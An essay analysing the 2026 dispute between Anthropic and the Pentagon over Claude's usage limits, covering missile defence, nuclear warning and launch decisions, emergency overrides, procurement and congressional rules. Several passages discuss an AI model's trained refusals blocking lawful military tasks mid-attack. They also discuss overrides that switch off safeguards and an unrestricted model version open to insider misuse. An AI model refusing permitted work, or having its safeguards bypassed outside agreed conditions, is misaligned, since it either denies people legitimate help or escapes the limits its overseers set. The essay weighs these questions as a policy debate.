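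Anthropic probably knows more than anyone else about how Claude fails in general. But it can't see what the military does with Claude on classified networks, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that model builders rarely understand nuclear operations. Knowing a product's weaknesses is also a better reason to warn the buyer than to stop the buyer, who may have good reason to accept the risk, as a general under fire may when sending a twelve-tonne truck across a bridge that is safe only for ten.

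A developer might answer that some customers don't listen to warnings. Hegseth's January strategy, which Tillipman quotes, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A company with a customer like that would understandably want a ban in the contract, but it would still be overruling an elected government about how much risk that government's soldiers should take.

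Anthropic objects to mass surveillance mostly because of democratic values, so the argument from reliability does little to support that ban. This hardly matters during a missile attack, because shooting down a missile doesn't require mass surveillance of Americans. Only the ban on autonomous weapons could interfere with missile defense.

Deadlines make errors harder to catch, as the experiment with pathologists suggests. But failing to act can be irreversible too, if a warhead destroys a city that an interceptor could have saved. A shortage of time therefore favours the limit only if acting wrongly would be worse than not acting.

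### The case for Congress

In *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) argues that the negotiation itself was the problem. He thinks rules for military AI should come from a democratic process and outlast the people who wrote them, and that a private deal between a defense secretary and a chief executive meets neither requirement. Congress already sets conditions on weapons, intelligence collection and contractors, so it could do the same for AI.

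Rozenshtein mostly sympathises with Anthropic, but asks readers to imagine that in 2029, under a different administration, xAI refuses to let the government use its model for asylum cases or civil rights enforcement. Many of Anthropic's supporters would then want the president to be free to drop xAI. He also doubts that one company's limits can restrain the government, which can get an unrestricted model elsewhere.

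Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, also wants Congress to step in (*Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, 2026). Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Thom Tillis wanted the same, at least on surveillance, and that the Democrat Gary Peters complained about the Pentagon's "incredibly tight" deadline.

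Lawfare reports that Michael also called Anthropic's position "undemocratic" and refused to let a company set policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". According to Rozenshtein, Congress has set some reporting requirements and governance structures, but no substantive rules on which uses of AI the military may pursue. So for now, Michael's standard would leave most of these choices to the Pentagon.

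Ball agrees that new policy should normally be made by law, but calls the idea of passing a law "increasingly a joke" in today's America. People who want a rule soon therefore use contracts and executive orders instead. His view seems a little too gloomy about military AI, because Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and a Senate committee has already put a ban on AI launch decisions into its draft of the next one. Michael Horowitz notes a different, growing concern that parts of the Trump administration might not feel bound by rules that Congress sets (Nguyen and Horowitz).

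Michael's complaint about predicting the future applies even more to a law than to a contract, because a company can waive a contract term in minutes, but Congress can't amend a statute while a missile is in the air. A law is a good way to forbid the few things that should never be allowed, but a poor way to set detailed conditions for interception software that may change every few months.

### Limits agreed in advance and vetoes

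Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. Amodei (2026) replied in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the two bans concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making".

If officers know in advance that Claude may not fire a weapon by itself, they can buy other software and practise with it before an attack. If the developer instead holds a veto, they might not learn that they need other software until the missile is in the air, and permission would depend on whether an executive answered the phone.

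But vague wording can turn an advance limit into a veto. Suppose an officer can't tell whether "lethal autonomous warfare" includes destroying an unmanned missile. If the company decides what the phrase means, the officer has to call the company. Letting the Pentagon decide avoids the call, but the Pentagon can then interpret the ban so narrowly that it no longer forbids much. Tillipman thinks the key difference between Anthropic's approach and OpenAI's is who interprets the limits, because OpenAI left that to the government.

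Before signing, the two sides could test the contract's wording by giving a military officer and a company lawyer the same 50 scenarios, in separate rooms without phones, and asking each which uses the contract allows. The two sides could then settle in writing any disagreements that somebody might otherwise have to resolve during an attack. The "just call me every time" offer that Michael described to Pirate Wires would fail this test badly. A written exception for missile defence, which Anthropic says it offered in every draft, would probably pass.

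A supplier that could withdraw its model during an operation would have a veto over it, even if the supplier's terms banned no uses. Michael told Pirate Wires that he feared this after the Venezuela raid. Amodei promised that if the Pentagon dropped Claude, Anthropic would keep supplying it "for as long as required" to avoid disruption. A contract clause against withdrawal during hostilities would be more reliable than a promise, since the next chief executive might not keep it.

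### Declining to sell

Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that a company may refuse to sell and that the Pentagon may refuse to buy. Rozenshtein writes that neither side gets to "conscript" the other. In a Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer, Ball said that the solution was "to cancel the contract". Anthropic's lawyer said much the same in the appeals court, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The podcast host Wiblin (2026) has called for more government oversight of AI for years, but he objects to Hegseth labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk instead of ending the contract. His two positions are consistent, because a government can regulate an industry without punishing a company for the terms it offers.

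Whether a company should sell its model for some uses and not others is less clear. Michael argues that no company should supply the Pentagon with AI and then forbid "Department of War things" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). But a company that supplies a model for intelligence analysis and not for firing weapons has only turned down part of the business, and the Pentagon can take that part to another supplier.

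This stops working when the military has only one supplier. If that supplier refuses a task, the military may be unable to do it, whatever its officials decide. Ma describes defence leaders' shock when they realised how much they relied on Claude. The government's complaint about private power was therefore stronger in January 2026 than it is now that the government has other suppliers.

A refusal also means something different once a war has begun. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Claude at least until a replacement was ready if Anthropic told the military to stop using it. It seems fair to expect a company that sold a model for use in a war not to withdraw it halfway through, and to expect the government not to use the same war to add uses that the company declined to sell. Ball warns about where government pressure to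 add uses could lead, imagining the military asking Google for everyone's search data and threatening it with the same designation if it objects.

### The comparison with aircraft

In an interview that CDR Salamander transcribed, Michael recalled telling Anthropic, "You don't tell me where I can fly a plane to." Rozenshtein makes the same comparison, saying nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 and then choose its missions.

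Ball replies that defence contracts restrict use all the time. A telecommunications company may forbid the use of its system in certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions. But he distinguishes a technical limit, such as telling the Air Force that a jet "is not certified" above some altitude, from a policy limit, such as telling it that "you may not fly" there. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons looks to him like a bit of both. He thinks the military probably shouldn't accept policy limits and companies probably shouldn't ask for them, although no law forbids them and they are very hard to tell apart from technical ones.

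Without test results, it is difficult to separate a developer's engineering judgement from its moral judgement. An aircraft manufacturer can show the buyer the speed at which a wing failed in tests. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its view came from training and testing Claude, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but no published results seem to show how often Claude picks the wrong target. If Anthropic said that Claude had misidentified 2% of targets and that the company would lift its ban at 0.1%, the ban would be a technical limit much like an altitude rating.

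A pilot who has to climb above an aircraft's certified altitude to escape a missile can do so and settle any warranty dispute later. A military user could likewise breach Anthropic's contract terms during an attack, because nothing in the software enforces them. A trained refusal is more like flight software that prevents a pilot from turning too sharply. Air forces accept such software in some jets, but they test it first, and pilots know exactly what it will do. Nobody can yet predict a language model's refusals that precisely.

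Aircraft and missiles are a poor guide in one respect, because their uses are easier to predict than a language model's. A missile's manufacturer knows roughly what the buyer will do with it and can test it for that. The same language model can summarise a report or help to plan a strike, and the Inquirer notes that the military uses of AI keep changing. The company can't certify a model for every use, nor can the Pentagon test it for every use. Any list of bans is therefore incomplete, but "all lawful purposes" also covers many uses that nobody has tried.

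### Four uses during an attack

The arguments lead to different answers depending on what the military wants the model to do.

| Use | What matters most | Should a developer's limit be able to block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interception | There are only seconds to act, and a mistake usually wastes an interceptor | No |
| Assessing the warning | A wrong assessment could mislead the president, but losing the tool suddenly would waste time | No, but conditions agreed before the sale should still apply |
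| Drafting retaliation options | Officers already have other plans | Only if they know about the limit beforehand |
| Deciding to launch | Nobody can undo a mistaken launch | Yes |

The government's case is strongest for missile interception. Michael told Pirate Wires that AI might have to tell a warhead from a decoy and choose which weapon to fire within 90 seconds. Anthropic says it is willing to allow missile defence, so the contract should permit it. Reliability remains a concern, especially if an automatic system might hit a crewed rocket, but the Pentagon can address that through testing. A rule that forbids using a model because it misses too many warheads would be hard to defend if the interceptors would otherwise go unused and a city would be hit. A better reason not to use a language model for interception is that ordinary fire-control software does it better.

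The developer's knowledge is most useful for warning assessments, but neither of Anthropic's bans seems to cover them. A company could reasonably sell its model on the condition that officers never use it as their only evidence of an attack. The condition would work like a safety rating, and officers could follow it without calling anyone. A filter that cut off the model's summary halfway through an attack would be much worse, because the team would lose a minute or more when it had little time to spare.

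Refusing to draft retaliation options isn't always the cautious choice for an AI model. In a massive attack, the refusal would make little difference because the president would still have the "black book". In a regional war, the model might have helped planners find a smaller or non-nuclear response, and without it the president might end up choosing from larger plans. Using the model also carries a risk, because a person can formally make the decision and still rely on options that a badly tested model wrote. The Pentagon and the developer should decide well before any crisis whether the model will do this work, so that planners can train with other tools if it won't.

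The three arguments mostly lead to the same conclusion about the launch decision itself. Pentagon policy requires a human to decide, current models are far too unreliable, and a Senate committee wants a ban. A developer's limit could still matter, because the president can change the Pentagon's policy. If the president did so before Congress passed a ban, letting a model decide might count as a lawful use, and the developer's limit would be one of the few barriers left.

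If a developer's limits held during an attack, the president could still order a launch, officers could still send the order and crews could still carry it out. The limits would only prevent the president from leaving the choice to that company's software. The obvious objection, that a company would be blocking an elected president, therefore overstates what the limits do. A company has every right to refuse to let its software make that choice, and nobody's defence depends on the software making it.

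### Emergency overrides

One possible compromise is an emergency override that would switch off a developer's limits when an attack began, but no developer or government seems to have published a detailed plan for one. NSPM-11's waivers for "operational imperatives" let an agency keep a supplier it would otherwise have to drop, but they don't make a model perform a task it refuses.

Somebody would have to declare the emergency. If the company declared it, the Pentagon would again have to call the company. The president is the most accountable choice, but in Blair's timeline the president starts deliberating at minute 10, and a space interceptor may have to launch 45 seconds after the enemy's missile. A duty officer could act much sooner, but would know little beyond what the first sensor had reported. Software that declared the emergency by itself would be fastest, but it would remove the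 limits on AI when a sensor fault was most likely to mislead everyone.

In the earlier illustration of a single alarm in calm times, the chance of a real attack was about 1%. If one such alarm were enough to trigger the override, about 99 out of 100 overrides would be mistakes. The American record from 1979 and early 1980 gives a rough idea of how often this could happen. If every call about a possible threat to North America had triggered the override, it would have gone off 147 times in 18 months, or about twice a week. If only threat assessment conferences had triggered it, it would have gone off four times, all of them false alarms.

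Lifting a developer's limits on missile interception because of a false alarm would usually do little harm. But letting software choose a nuclear launch on a false alarm could start a war, so no alarm should ever allow that. Any override should therefore apply only to named tasks. It shouldn't allow mass surveillance, for example, because a government could otherwise declare an emergency to get around a ban that has nothing to do with missiles.

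Ending an override is also a problem. On 6 June 1980, bomber crews stayed on alert for 13 minutes after NORAD had said there was no attack. An override could expire after 30 minutes, about the length of one missile flight, unless a named officer renewed it. The Pentagon could then report each use to Congress.

Overrides also can't remove refusals that come from training, so the military would need a second version of the model without them, already installed and tested. That version would be on the network all year, and an insider could use it when there was no emergency. Officers would also have to practise with it, since a model may behave quite differently without its usual safeguards.

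Overrides are therefore less useful than they sound. When only seconds are available, nobody has time to declare an emergency, so the permission must already be in place. When hours are available, the Pentagon can call the company or use another tool. An override helps only when the time available falls between these, for example if a filter wrongly blocks a warning report, and even then a backup that needs no override would be better.

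### Arrangements that could work

Most of the practical proposals aim to settle the matter before an attack. They differ in who ends up with the last word.

| Arrangement | Ready in the first minute? | Who has the last word? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions written beforehand | Yes, if the wording is clear | Whoever interprets the contract | Attacks that nobody foresaw |
| Government-held switches | Yes, if duty officers control them | The Pentagon | No protection against misuse by the Pentagon |
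| Several suppliers | Only if the backup is already running | The Pentagon | Pressure on companies to drop their limits |
| Independent testing | Yes, because it happens earlier | The testers, if the Pentagon must follow their results | No real attacks to test on |
| Statute | Yes | Congress and the courts | Slow to change |

Written exceptions are the easiest option, and Anthropic has already offered the most important one. They should cover broad categories, and the contract should state what happens when a case is unclear. The officer should be free to act in defence against incoming missiles and drones, but the ban should stand for anything that kills people without a human decision. This would deal with much of Michael's complaint about unforeseen attacks, because the officer would usually know what the contract allows even in an attack nobody foresaw.

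A government-held switch would let officers loosen a filter without asking the developer. NSPM-11 points in this direction, but the switch would conflict with OpenAI's control of its own filters. Tillipman asks which term would prevail if those filters blocked a lawful use. She thinks Hegseth's strategy suggests an answer, because it directs the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped the government would work with the company "even if our safety stack annoys them".

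If the Pentagon holds the switch, someone else needs to check how the Pentagon uses it. NSPM-11 makes commanders responsible for keeping AI use within the law, which Horowitz thinks is the right principle. The privacy group EPIC is much more sceptical, complaining in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. A log that congressional staff can read and the Pentagon can't edit would be more convincing evidence of how the Pentagon uses the switch than either view of the administration's character.

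Buying from several suppliers would solve much of the dispute, because if one refused a use, another could accept it, and no company would have a veto. The White House gave agencies 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to revise their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in advanced models from several companies. Competition gives the government more freedom of action, but it makes each company's limits less effective at keeping AI out of dangerous uses. Altman predicted that at least one rival would tell the Pentagon, "We'll do whatever you want." Switching models may not help, however, if the replacement refuses the same requests.

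Independent testing could let both sides measure reliability rather than argue about it. NSPM-11 orders standard testing methods for national security AI by the same October date, and a plan that should include a test range. Vinh Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation. Independence matters because Anthropic has reasons to defend its bans, and a Pentagon office that wants the software has reasons to pass it. If independent testers found that a model intercepted missiles better than existing software, the developer's main objection would disappear, and if they found that it did worse, the Pentagon would have little reason to want it for that job. Such tests can't establish that a model would recognise a real nuclear attack, so they can justify far more trust in a model that intercepts missiles than in one that assesses warnings of an attack.

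Laws and regulations could either forbid developers' limits or require them. Ball suggested a purchasing rule that would bar companies from putting operational limits into contracts for classified AI, which would give the Pentagon what it wanted without blacklisting anyone. According to Tillipman, the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has already drafted a clause against AI systems that refuse requests because of a company's "discretionary policies". Rozenshtein's proposal would let Congress decide both what the military may buy and what companies must, or must not, build into their models.

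Congress could also approve particular systems instead of writing rules for every future use. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes this for the government functions most open to abuse. Applied to nuclear command, Congress would examine a warning or planning tool, possibly in secret session, before the military relied on it. This would be slow, but putting a language model into the warning centres is not urgent, and a committee could spend months on questions that a president would have no time to ask during an attack. *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Just Security, 2026) looks at other safeguards that members of Congress proposed this year. A ban on AI launch decisions is the easiest of these rules to write, because no plausible attack requires an exception to it.
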